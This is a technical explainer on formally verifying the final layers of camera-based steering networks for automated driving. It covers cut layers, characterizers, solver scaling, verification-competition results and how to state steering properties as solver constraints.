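# Verifying the last layers of camera-based steering networks for autonomous driving

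## Steering from camera images and what formal verification asks

An automated vehicle can steer with a neural network that takes in a camera image and returns a few driving quantities, such as the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system never behaves in a specified, unwanted way. Starting such a proof from the pixels is impractical for a steering network, so *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposes starting it a few layers before the output. Its running example is the property that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right.

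### Direct perception and its two rivals

Before 2015 there were two main ways to get from a camera image to a steering command. In mediated perception, separate programs find the lanes, signs, cars and pedestrians and merge them into a model of the surroundings, which a planner uses to decide what to do. In end-to-end control, one network maps the image directly to a steering angle, as Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN did in 1989.

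In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) criticized both full scene modeling and end-to-end control. Driving only requires a direction and a speed, so a full scene model includes much that is irrelevant to planning, and each part of it is a hard vision problem. For example, a lane detector may mistake a guardrail or a crack in the asphalt for a lane marking. An end-to-end network that learns from several drivers gets contradictory training labels for nearly identical images, because behind a slow car one driver follows, another passes on the left and a third passes on the right.

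Their third way, direct perception, borrows its name and its main idea from the psychologist James Gibson, who called the possibilities for action that surroundings offer an animal "affordances". For a car on a motorway, Chen and colleagues reduced these to 13 numbers: the angle between the car and the road, distances to the lane markings, and distances to the cars ahead. A network estimates the 13 numbers from the image, and a short hand-written controller does the rest. Its steering rule is a single line,

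steering command = C × (angle − distance to lane centre / road width),

where C is a coefficient that varies with the driving conditions.

They trained the network on 484,815 screenshots from 12 hours of human driving in a racing game, TORCS. On new tracks in the game it drove without a collision, and its distance estimates were reliable up to about 30 metres. An end-to-end network trained for comparison followed an empty lane easily but frequently hit the car in front in traffic. Outside the game, they tested only perception and did not steer a real car. On real street photographs, a second network located nearby cars about as accurately as a standard car detector, with a mean error of 6.30 metres against 6.27.

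*Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Vianney and Cao, 2019) still described most autonomous vehicles as using mediated perception together with detailed 3D maps. Meanwhile, the meaning of "affordance" had broadened. Cheng and colleagues also apply the word to the next waypoint, which is more a small part of a plan than a description of the road.

Research has since moved further in that direction. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that trajectories have become the dominant output. A controller can follow a trajectory, and engineers can check it for collisions or for leaving the drivable area, which is hard to do with a bare steering command. The survey also counts DeepDriving as end-to-end, since the term now covers almost any system that learns with the final driving behaviour as its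 goal. Companies disagree about how many conventional components to keep around the network. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that go from raw sensor data to steering commands, while Waymo holds that pure end-to-end systems don't meet its safety standard. That view also suits Waymo commercially, as it has the longest head start. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that its own model is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects and road elements, and that a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. NVIDIA describes a similar pairing for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which a learned system does the core driving and a classical safety system runs in parallel. The network that Cheng and colleagues examined, built by Audi, was a hot standby, ready to take over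 from a main system.

### A network as a chain of functions

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Write g⁽ˡ⁾ for layer number l. Feeding an image, in, through the first l layers gives

f⁽ˡ⁾(in) = g⁽ˡ⁾(… g⁽²⁾(g⁽¹⁾(in))),

and the whole network of L layers is the composition f⁽ᴸ⁾ = g⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ g⁽¹⁾, where the function furthest to the right acts first.

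Inside a typical layer, each neuron forms a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This simplicity helps verification because, once we know which ReLU neurons are at zero and which are positive, the layers reduce to linear formulas, for which mathematicians have had good tools for decades.

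The proof that Cheng and colleagues propose starts at a chosen layer, the cut layer. The layers up to and including it form the encoder, the layers after it form the head, and the values that one image produces at the cut layer are its feature vector. In DeepDriving, for example, the images have 280 × 210 = 58,800 pixels, and the last four layers have 4,096, 4,096, 256 and 13 neurons. If the 256-neuron layer is the cut layer, the encoder reduces each image to a feature vector of 256 numbers, and the head is a single layer that computes the 13 indicators from them.

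An engineer chooses where to divide a steering network into an encoder and a head, and the division does not cleanly separate seeing from steering. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe an end-to-end NVIDIA network, later known as PilotNet, whose last three layers they designed as a steering controller. They add that there is no clean break between the feature extractor and the controller, because all the layers learn together.

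### The verification question

A property of the kind at issue has two halves. The input condition, φ, is the situation it concerns: "the road bends right". The risk condition, ψ, is the unwanted output, in the form of linear inequalities that must all hold together. If one output is the sideways offset of the next waypoint in metres, with left as positive, "far left" might be the inequality offset ≥ 2 (the two metres are only an illustration). The verification question is then:

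Is there an image that satisfies φ and for which the network's output satisfies ψ?

If there is none, the network is safe with respect to φ and ψ. This is a narrow sense of "safe", since a network could pass and still steer into a parked lorry, which neither condition covers.

It makes sense to check for gross errors such as "far left" and ignore small ones, because driving quantities have no single exactly correct value. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) reports very preliminary experiments in which people marked the centre of the lane twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image. The two marks were commonly 10 pixels apart, so a property that required an exact match with one mark would often reject the other.

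A toy network helps explain the vocabulary of verification. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − x), and the output a + b, which is always 1. A verification method that tracks only the range of each neuron finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and therefore that the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is an over-approximation because it contains every possible output, along with many values that cannot occur.

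If the risk condition is "output ≥ 2.5", the computed range rules it out, which proves the network safe. If the condition is "output ≥ 1.5", the range cannot rule it out, even though the network never produces such an output. The method is sound because it never declares a false property proved, but it is not complete because it fails to prove some true ones. A complete method would account for a and b depending on the same x and would prove the second property as well, but it would require more computation.

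When a proof fails, the solver (the program that carries out the search) can return a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy both the input condition and the risk condition. In the toy network, a = 1 and b = 1 would be a counterexample for the risk condition "output ≥ 1.5", although no x produces both values at once. A counterexample from an over-approximation can therefore be a false alarm, and someone has to check whether any real input produces it.

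Bojarski and colleagues tested their networks in a simulator on about three hours and 100 miles of recorded New Jersey driving, counting an intervention each time the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. On the road, their car steered itself for about 98% of a typical drive, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, and it covered 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway with no interventions. These results are useful, but they concern only the images the camera recorded. Another image of a right-hand bend might still produce a hard left. A proof would cover every image that satisfies φ, but only for the property someone specified, whereas a test drive can reveal problems no one foresaw. Bojarski and colleagues listed methods for verifying robustness among the work still to do.

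### Two obstacles at the pixels

A solver needs φ as constraints on the input pixels, and nobody knows how to write "the road bends right" that way. The same bend is bright in sunshine and nearly black at night, rain blurs it, and a lorry may hide half of it, so no workable set of inequalities on individual pixel values separates right-hand bends from other roads. Cheng and colleagues call this the specification problem. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues had already found it in image classifiers in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). These classifiers have no formal specification "in the usual sense" because the standard is what a human would see in the picture.

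They instead check a narrower property called local robustness. They take one photograph and a small region of altered versions of it, with scratches or a change of lighting, for instance, and search that region for an image that the network classifies differently. If an exhaustive search finds none, the network's decision on that photograph is safe within the region. Much of the appeal of local robustness is that it needs no description of what the photograph shows, but for the same reason it cannot be used to state a requirement about all right-hand bends.

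Without φ, the solver would consider every possible image. The only constraint would be that each pixel lies in [0,1], the range to which engineers commonly rescale pixel values. The steering property would then fail immediately, since the possible images include left-hand bends, where steering left is correct. Even for an output that is wrong on every road, a more serious problem would remain, because nearly all the images that [0,1] permits show no road. At 256 shades of grey, the number of different images of DeepDriving's size has more than 141,000 digits, and the great majority look like television static. Training has shaped the network's output on pictures of roads and hardly at all on static, so for almost any output, there is very likely an image that produces it. Nothing in the solver favours plausible images over absurd ones. Cheng and colleagues report that verification from this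 starting point always produced counterexamples, and that experts rejected the images, some of which had no texture at all, as too far from anything a camera would record.

The experts had in mind the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather and traffic for which the makers intend the driving function. A useful proof would cover only the images that can occur within the ODD. But "an image that can occur on a German motorway" is no easier to express as constraints on pixels than "bends right".

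The other obstacle is scale. In the worst case, a complete method has to consider two cases for every ReLU neuron, one where it is at zero and one where it is positive, and the cases multiply. Fifty undecided neurons already allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion. Solvers discard most of them without examining them closely, but image networks have far more than fifty neurons. Huang and colleagues mention a small network for handwritten digits with 21,632 neurons in its first layer alone. PilotNet, modest by present standards, has about 27 million connections. Inputs have grown too. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes a driving network that takes six camera views with eight frames each, at 512 × 512 pixels, plus a front image at 1,024 × 1,024, or about 13.6 million pixels for each planned trajectory. Methods that track only ranges cope better with size but are less precise. The slack that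 the toy network showed after one layer tends to build up over many layers, until the output range is too wide to prove anything.

Cheng and colleagues avoid both obstacles by excluding the pixels from the proof. An engineer picks a cut layer close to the output and trains a small classifier, the characterizer, to tell from the feature vector at that layer whether the road bends right. Recorded driving data define a region of feature values, and a solver searches it for a feature vector that the characterizer classifies as a right-hand bend but for which the head outputs "far left". If none exists, the property holds for every image whose feature vector lies in the region, provided the characterizer recognises the bends correctly. In the running vehicle, a monitor raises a warning whenever a feature vector falls outside the region.

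## Choosing the layer to start from

A proof that starts at the cut layer doesn't involve images, so it needs an argument that connects it to them. Cheng and colleagues give this argument in a lemma with a one-line proof. The lemma holds for any layer, but the choice of layer determines how much the solver has to compute and how many false alarms the solver raises.

### From feature vectors back to images

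Let n be any list of numbers with one entry per neuron of the cut layer. Let h(n) = 1 if the characterizer classifies n as a right-hand bend, and let head(n) be the output that the remaining layers compute from n.

By Lemma 1, the network is safe with respect to φ and ψ if there is no n for which h(n) = 1 and head(n) satisfies ψ.

To prove it, suppose the network is not safe. Then some image satisfies φ, and the network's output for it satisfies ψ. The encoder turns this image into a feature vector n*. Since the image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer recognises bends correctly, h(n*) = 1. The head receives only n*, so the network's output is head(n*), which therefore satisfies ψ. But we assumed that no vector meets both conditions.

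Cheng and colleagues assume a characterizer that classifies every image correctly, but the argument only requires that it output yes for every right-hand bend. If it also outputs yes for some straight roads, the solver searches more vectors than necessary and may fail to find a proof, but any proof it finds is still valid. The encoder also has to meet very few requirements, and it may have a hundred million weights or use operations that no solver supports.

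The converse of the lemma is false, because a vector n can satisfy both conditions even if no image produces it. In the toy network with a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − x), suppose the cut comes right after a and b, so that the head computes a + b. Real inputs only produce pairs that add up to 1. A solver that may pick any pair can pick a = 2 and b = 2, which gives an output of 4. It therefore reports a counterexample even for the risk condition "output ≥ 2.5", which simple range tracking from the input had ruled out.

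The same thing happens in real networks. If DeepDriving's cut layer is the one with 256 neurons, its head computes 13 outputs as weighted sums of 256 numbers. Finding a vector that produces 13 particular outputs means solving 13 equations in 256 unknowns, which is possible for practically any choice of outputs. Only the characterizer could then exclude the dangerous vectors, and its training did not determine how it classifies vectors far from those that real images produce. Searching all possible vectors is therefore "overly conservative", as Cheng and colleagues put it. The lemma's proof also works within the smaller region that engineers search in practice.

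Moving the cut towards the output makes this problem worse. Suppose an engineer keeps the same characterizer, which reads a late layer, and compares searching all vectors at that layer with searching all vectors at an earlier one. Every vector at the earlier layer leads to some vector at the later layer, but the later layer also admits vectors that nothing at the earlier layer can produce. So any property that holds in the late search also holds in the early one, but a property that holds in the early search can fail in the late one. This relationship may not hold once each search is limited to a region taken from recorded data, because the later layer's region may happen to be tighter. Engineers may still cut late because the search then takes less computation.

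### What the cut saves

A ReLU neuron is easy for a solver to handle if its weighted sum always stays on one side of zero. A sum that stays between 0.2 and 3 passes through unchanged, and one that stays between −2 and −0.1 becomes zero, so the solver can replace the neuron with a linear formula in either case. If the sum can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, the neuron is undecided and the solver may have to check both possibilities. Each undecided neuron therefore doubles the number of cases to check in the worst case.

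A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A convolution layer that turns it into 64 maps of 112 × 112 values has 802,816 ReLUs. If all of them were undecided, the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs would have 241,672 digits for this layer alone. A hypothetical head with two layers of 40 and 30 ReLUs has at most 2⁷⁰ combinations, or about 1.2 × 10²¹.

With 70 neurons, there are still too many combinations to check one at a time, which would take around 37,000 years at a billion per second. But a solver has a realistic chance of ruling them all out in large groups. The characterizer adds its own ReLUs to the search, which is a good reason to keep it small.

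The number of ReLUs in the head depends heavily on where the network is cut. DeepDriving's last four layers have 4,096, 4,096, 256 and 13 neurons. Assuming the hidden layers use ReLU, a cut at the first of these layers leaves a head with 4,352 ReLUs, and a cut at the second leaves 256. A cut at the 256-neuron layer leaves none, so only the characterizer introduces case distinctions.

However, counting neurons exaggerates the saving, because the number of undecided neurons also depends on how widely the values at the start of the proof can vary. Suppose a neuron in the head computes ReLU(2a − b) from two features. For one photograph, let a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and suppose a small disturbance of the pixels moves each feature by at most 0.05. Then 2a − b stays between 0.65 and 0.95, so the neuron is decided. A steering property has to cover all right-hand bends, so a and b might range from 0 to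 1 and 2a − b from −1 to 2, which leaves the same neuron undecided. A head with a few hundred ReLUs and a wide region can therefore be harder to verify than a complete image network with a tiny disturbance around one photograph.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that exploits this effect. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen made the problems with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but previously decided neurons become undecided. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it holds.

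### Timings from a small driving network

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, an early study by Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), shows how hard it is to predict solver times. It verified networks that suggest how a car should move on a motorway. Their 84 inputs described the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the condition of the road, but included no images. In size and position, these networks therefore resemble the head of a camera network more than a whole one. They output a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration.

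The networks were required never to suggest a large velocity to the left while another vehicle is there. The team translated each network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and used a solver to find the largest mean velocity to the left. The networks are labeled 4×10 to 4×60, evidently for four hidden layers of 10 to 60 neurons each. The team used a cloud machine with 12 cores.

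| Neurons per hidden layer | Largest leftward velocity (m/s) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 549.1 |
| 25 | 2.11 | 28.2 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 645.9 |
| 50 | 1.73 | 13,351.2 |
| 60 | not found | time-out |
| 60 (fixed bound only) | proved never above 3 | 11,059.8 |

The solver's running time went from a few seconds to almost four hours while the width grew fivefold, but it did not rise steadily, and the network of width 20 took almost twenty times as long as the one of width 25. An estimate of the running time based on the number of neurons can therefore be far too high or far too low.

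At width 60, the solver timed out while computing the maximum velocity, but it proved in about three hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s. This is encouraging for steering properties, because a risk condition such as "far left" needs only a fixed bound of this sort.

The worst-case velocities matter as much as the times. They ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 m/s, even though all the networks had learned from the same data, which the team had first checked for examples of the dangerous manoeuvre. With an illustrative limit of 1 m/s, the networks of width 10 and 20 would pass and those of width 25, 40 and 50 would fail. Because the widths differ, the table doesn't show how much of the variation is due to size and how much to chance in training. Still, if a proof fails, it seems worth training another network before giving up on the property.

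These times are now out of date. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is a better guide to what solvers can do with a small network today. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers, more than the largest motion predictor. In the original study, verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools solved all 186 verification problems for these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. I don't expect every head with 300 ReLUs to be this easy to verify, though.

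ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a solver can divide their ranges into small pieces and check each piece separately. A typical cut layer has dozens or hundreds of features, which would produce far too many pieces to check.

### What a valid cut requires

The proof of Lemma 1 requires that the head's only input be the feature vector. This is true of every cut in a plain chain of layers, but many driving networks aren't built that way, so an engineer has to check that every path from the input to the output passes through the cut layer.

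Skip connections are the most common exception. A residual block computes x + F(x), where F consists of several layers and x bypasses them. If the cut lies inside F, x reaches the output without passing through the cut, and the proof would leave out part of what determines the steering. The simplest fix is to cut after the addition. If that isn't possible, the bypassing values must be added to the solver as variables alongside n. Lemma 1 then holds by the same proof, with the longer list in place of n. This works well for a few values, but a skip connection from the convolution layer described above would add 802,816.

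A network may also receive the vehicle's speed after the camera layers. Speed then becomes one more variable, with a range of, say, 0 to 130 km/h. The proof covers every combination of speed and feature vector, and unlikely ones, such as a clear motorway at walking pace, may cause some false alarms. If the engineer fixes the speed at 80 km/h to avoid them, the proof holds only at that speed.

If the network takes a navigation command as input, steering far to the left can be correct even when the road bends right, because the command may be "turn left at the junction". The engineer should therefore make "follow the road" part of the input condition and run the solver with the command set to that value.

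In a recurrent network, the head may also receive a state carried over from the previous image. That state needs its own region, which must contain every state that can arise during a whole drive. A network that processes several frames at once avoids this problem if all the frames pass through the cut layer. With several cameras, the cut should come after the network merges their features, or else n must contain the features of every camera. The characterizer, too, may read only values that the solver can compute from its variables.

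The solver must also be able to represent every operation in the head. A MILP can exactly encode weighted sums, ReLUs and batch normalization, a rescaling step that after training only multiplies by one constant and adds another. The last layers of the Audi network consisted of ReLU and batch normalization, so Cheng and colleagues could use exact methods.

Smooth functions such as the sigmoid are not piecewise linear, and neither are the attention layers of transformers, which multiply computed values with each other. Some tools enclose them between simpler bounds, which keeps the method sound but makes it less precise. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT handle transformers, whereas Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. If the only smooth function is the last step, the engineer can often remove it. For example, tanh always increases with its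 input, so "tanh(z) ≥ 0.5" means the same as "z ≥ 0.55" (rounded), and the solver can work with z.

An engineer also has to give the solver the head and the characterizer together, because they share n. The engineer can join them into one network with both sets of outputs. The 2026 version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification questions, also allows a single question to involve several networks.

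### How far verification of whole networks has come

The size of an image network is no longer enough reason to cut it. The annual competition VNN-COMP gives verification tools the same problems on rented computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams, and eleven submitted tools in 2026. The largest network that year was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, the same number as in the example above. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of its properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes.

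The table gives the best result of any tool on several sets of image problems. "Settled" means the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Network | Input values | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 150,528 | 18 of 18 proved |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 178 of 200 settled |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 160 of 200 settled |
| Small YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 66 of 72 proved |
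| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 settled, all by counterexample |

These are not success rates for ordinary images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems exclude images that a basic method could already verify, so the remaining ones are harder than average. The best tool settled 38 of another 60 problems, a set that deliberately includes cases α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. By contrast, VGG16's perfect score includes easier properties that allow only a single pixel to change, and Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the disturbances.

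Results for transformers are harder to interpret. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and each pixel may change by at most 1/255. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool reported 123. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the gap. The benchmark's creators had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the problems are a poor test of whether a tool reports proofs of false properties.

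The properties matter more for steering than the sizes. Nearly all the image problems concern local robustness, and the permitted changes can be tiny. In one set on indoor robots, the classification has to stay the same when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The best tools settled 99 of these 100 problems. But images of right-hand bends on two different motorways differ by vastly more than images taken before and after such a small camera movement.

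Another way to get a meaningful input condition is to put a trained image generator in front of the controller and verify the two as a single network. One set of 60 problems does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The inputs are then four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 problems. For a road, a generator with curvature among its inputs would turn "bends right" into a simple range, without a cut or a characterizer. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and real camera images may differ from them in ways that affect the controller.

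An engineer should now try verifying the whole network first if the question is whether small changes to a given photograph can alter the steering and the network is a convolutional one of roughly VGG16's size. A condition such as "the road bends right" still requires cutting the network unless a trustworthy generator is available, because a faster solver does not help express the condition in pixels. Scale can also force a cut. The competition's largest input had 1.2 million values, and the tools found only counterexamples there. Those results show that the tested properties were false, but not whether the tools could have proved a true one. AutoE2E takes in more than ten times as many pixels.

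It makes sense to start at the last hidden layer and move backwards only as far as necessary. The last hidden layer gives the solver the least work, but it may no longer contain the information that the characterizer needs. Moving back also makes sense if the solver keeps returning feature vectors that no image would produce. Each step back adds ReLUs, and at some point the solver stops finishing in a reasonable time. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, went back as far as the end of the convolutions in a model vehicle's network, and chose that point largely because of what verification tools could handle.

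## Stating the steering property

After choosing the cut layer, an engineer must translate "never steer far to the left when the road bends right" into a form a solver can process. The risk condition ψ can be written as a few inequalities on the outputs, but the input condition φ requires a trained classifier, and for some conditions no classifier at the cut layer can determine whether they hold.

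### Writing the risk condition

Suppose a network outputs the next waypoint, x metres ahead and y metres to the left, and a heading θ in degrees, also positive to the left. "Far left" could mean y ≥ 2, θ ≥ 15, or a waypoint at least 20 degrees to the left of straight ahead. These values are illustrative. Since tan 20° is about 0.364, the last condition is y − 0.364x ≥ 0 for any waypoint in front of the car, so it is linear like the other two.

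An output is unwanted only if it satisfies every inequality in ψ. Adding an inequality therefore shrinks the unwanted region, which makes the property easier to prove but weaker. For example, if ψ is "y ≥ 2 and θ ≥ 15", a network that puts the waypoint three metres to the left with a heading of zero passes.

If either output is unacceptable on its own, the unwanted outputs form two regions. The solver then has to run once with y ≥ 2 and once with θ ≥ 15, and the network is safe only if neither run finds a counterexample. Requirements that describe the allowed outputs usually need several runs. For example, "y between −3 and 0, and θ between −20 and 0" describes a rectangle, and an output can fall outside any of its four sides, so the solver needs four runs. For a network that scores the commands left, right, accelerate and decelerate, "fails to decelerate" means that at least one of the other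 three scores is as high or higher, which takes three runs. If an unwanted region has a curved edge, the straight-edged regions should cover all of it. This keeps the proof valid but causes some false alarms.

The threshold should depend on what the car can tolerate. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, derive one for small steering networks in the driving simulator CARLA. Their lanes are 3.5 metres wide and their car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. If the car drives at speed v with wheelbase L, a constant steering error Δδ (in radians) moves it sideways by

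offset = v² T² Δδ / (2L)

after T seconds. At 8.94 m/s (20 mph), with L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, the car uses up its 0.668 metres when the error is about 0.84 degrees. The team chose T by fitting it to laps on which cars began to leave the lane. Because the speed enters squared, the same calculation at 80 km/h allows only about 0.14 degrees.

A limit of this kind applies to a lasting error, whereas ψ applies to each image separately. When Ghalan and colleagues applied their limit to the worst single frame, they rejected networks that drove cleanly, so they averaged the steering deviation over the whole lap instead. The average can also mislead. On their second road, a network trained only in clear weather had an average deviation of 0.69 of the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 in low sun, yet it left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The team's explanation is doubtful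 because it relies on the average exceeding the limit in weaker fog and sun, whereas these laps were driven at full strength. For a condition on single images, it seems best to set the threshold so high that no momentary correction could justify exceeding it.

Signs and units also need checking. Ghalan and colleagues' networks output steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so two degrees is 0.029. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses negative values for left, so an engineer who wrote "≥" out of habit would prove something about steering right. A simple test is to evaluate ψ on recorded drives, where it should hold on some sharp left-hand bends and on no right-hand bend. If it holds on no image, the threshold may be so extreme that a proof would be of little use.

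### "Far left" and "straight ahead"

The threshold also affects whether the property can be proved. Using data from one segment of the German A9 motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved that, as long as feature vectors stay in the data region, the Audi network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead. They suspect that the main reason is an inherent limitation of the network.

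The geometry of a bend makes the difference plausible. On a bend of radius R, the lane centre d metres ahead lies about d²/(2R) to the side. With R = 500 metres and d = 20 metres, the correct waypoint is 0.4 metres to the right, or y = −0.4. A far-left waypoint at y = 2 is 2.4 metres from the correct one. If "straight" means −0.2 ≤ y ≤ 0.2, the unwanted region starts only 0.2 metres from the correct waypoint, so a slightly inaccurate network or a loose search region can easily allow an output there. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the correct waypoint would be 2 metres to the right, which is 1.8 metres from the unwanted region. An engineer who wants to exclude "straight" should therefore consider restricting φ to strong bends.

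Excluding "straight" doesn't exclude "far left", since these are separate regions. If the network must steer right, the risk condition is y ≥ −0.2, which covers both.

### Training the characterizer

Cheng and colleagues assume an oracle, in practice a person, who can say whether φ holds for a given image. The characterizer h learns to predict the oracle's label from the image's feature vector. The encoder's weights must stay fixed during training, because changing them would change the steering network being examined.

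Labellers need a rule for what counts as a right-hand bend, because a road with a radius of five kilometres bends right on a map but looks straight in a photograph. One could label a right-hand bend "yes" below a radius of 500 metres and "no" above 1,000 metres, and exclude the images in between from the training set. The property then concerns bends tighter than 500 metres, and h can accept some gentler ones without harm. If the recording car logged its position, most of the labels can come from a map.

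A linear classifier is a sensible first choice. It outputs yes when w·n + c ≥ 0, where n is the feature vector and training determines the weights w and the constant c. In the solver, this condition is a single inequality with no additional ReLUs. If the classifier makes too many mistakes, a small hidden layer may help.

Missed bends leave gaps in the proof, but straight roads misclassified as bends don't, so an engineer can lower the classification threshold, for example by counting a road as a bend whenever w·n + c ≥ −0.5.

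The test set should consist of whole drives not used in training. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so if an engineer shuffles the frames before splitting them, many test images will be near-copies of training images. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes an experiment on 22 dashcam videos, with one frame taken every two seconds and an 80/20 split of the resulting 3,143 frames. Its two networks reached test accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%. If frames from the same video landed on both sides of the split, as the description suggests, accuracy on a new drive could be lower. For a steering property, the test drives should also include bends at night, in rain and partly hidden by lorries, and someone should look at every bend that h misses.

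### The two assumptions

Cheng and colleagues base their proof on two assumptions about h. Perfect training means that h classifies every training image correctly. Perfect generalization means that, for every possible input, h outputs yes exactly when the input satisfies φ.

Perfect training is easy to check, but on a few hundred images it is no evidence that h has learned to recognise bends. With 256 features, a linear classifier can reproduce any labels on 257 images, even random ones, unless the feature vectors are affinely dependent.

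Perfect generalization is much stronger. As Cheng and colleagues state it, the property covers every array of numbers with the right dimensions. Most of these arrays look like static, and some contain pixel values that no camera produces. "The road bends right" is neither true nor false of static, so a person could not label it meaningfully.

We can fix this by letting φ mean "a camera image from the ODD in which the road bends right". Static then fails φ by definition, and it doesn't matter how h classifies static, because Lemma 1 only requires h to accept everything that satisfies φ. The proof still assumes that h accepts every right-hand bend the car can meet. Held-out drives can make this assumption credible but cannot establish it, so the probability that h misses a bend, which Cheng and colleagues call γ, limits what the proof guarantees.

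### When no characterizer can succeed

Suppose image A shows a car in the adjacent lane, image B shows an empty adjacent lane, and the encoder maps both to the same feature vector n. The characterizer's only input is n, so its output is the same for both images and wrong for one of them. A larger characterizer or more labelled images can't change this, because no function of n separates A from B. In the extreme case, every feature vector is equally likely to come from an image with a car or from one without, so the best possible characterizer is right half the time.

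Layers that output fewer values than they receive make such collisions possible. In DeepDriving, the 256-neuron layer receives 4,096 values, so these values can change in at least 3,840 independent directions without affecting any of the 256 weighted sums. Two real photographs will seldom produce exactly the same vector, but if their vectors are nearly the same, the classifier has to rely on tiny differences that may not hold on another drive.

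Cheng and colleagues ran into this kind of problem with the condition "traffic participants in adjacent lanes". The classifiers they trained on values from layers close to the output performed close to chance. They explain this with information bottleneck theory, under which a network that turns a large input into a small output discards information unrelated to the output by its last layers. If neighbouring cars don't affect the next waypoint, the late features need not contain information about them.

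This theory is disputed as a general account of deep learning. Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported in 2018 that the compression it predicts appeared with activation functions such as tanh, which level off at both ends, but not with ReLU, which the last layers of the Audi network use. The adjacent-lane failure may have a simpler explanation, though. If training never rewarded the network for keeping information about neighbouring cars, the network could have discarded it. Or the classifier may have been too small or trained on too few labelled images. An engineer can investigate by training the same kind of classifier on several earlier layers. If accuracy on held-out drives is higher for layers closer to the input, the later layers probably discarded the information.

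A coin-flip result also points to a possible problem with the steering. If the feature vector contains no information about a car alongside, the output can't depend on that car, and the network will suggest moving left just as readily when the left lane is occupied. Cheng and colleagues therefore expect that one could construct a counterexample, either by recording more data or by adversarial perturbation, which means searching for small changes to an image that mislead the network.

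The next step depends on why the property matters. Cutting the network at an earlier layer may make the condition expressible, but it also puts more ReLUs in the head. If the later layers ignore neighbouring cars, the solver will then probably show that the property is false, which is at least worth knowing.

Another option is to retrain the network with an additional task, such as detecting whether each adjacent lane is occupied. DeepDriving's outputs already include distances to the cars ahead, so its late features must retain some information about traffic. But the retrained network would need new tests, and it could detect a neighbouring car correctly without using that information to steer.

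Dropping the property can also be reasonable if the steering function never changes lanes and another component watches the adjacent traffic. The safety documentation should then assign the requirement to that component. Keeping the characterizer, which does no better than chance, would be the worst choice, since a proof based on it could leave out about half the images it was supposed to cover.

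### Specification networks that read the pixels

A classifier that reads the image itself doesn't depend on what information the steering network has retained. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call such a classifier a specification network. To express that a car must brake for stop signs, they train a network g to recognise stop signs and require the driving network f to output "decelerate" for every image in which g detects one. The solver receives both networks, with the same pixels as input to each.

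Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. A characterizer can follow this advice only in part, because it always depends on the steering network's encoder. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks. An assessor would then not have to rely on the manufacturer's definition of a stop sign.

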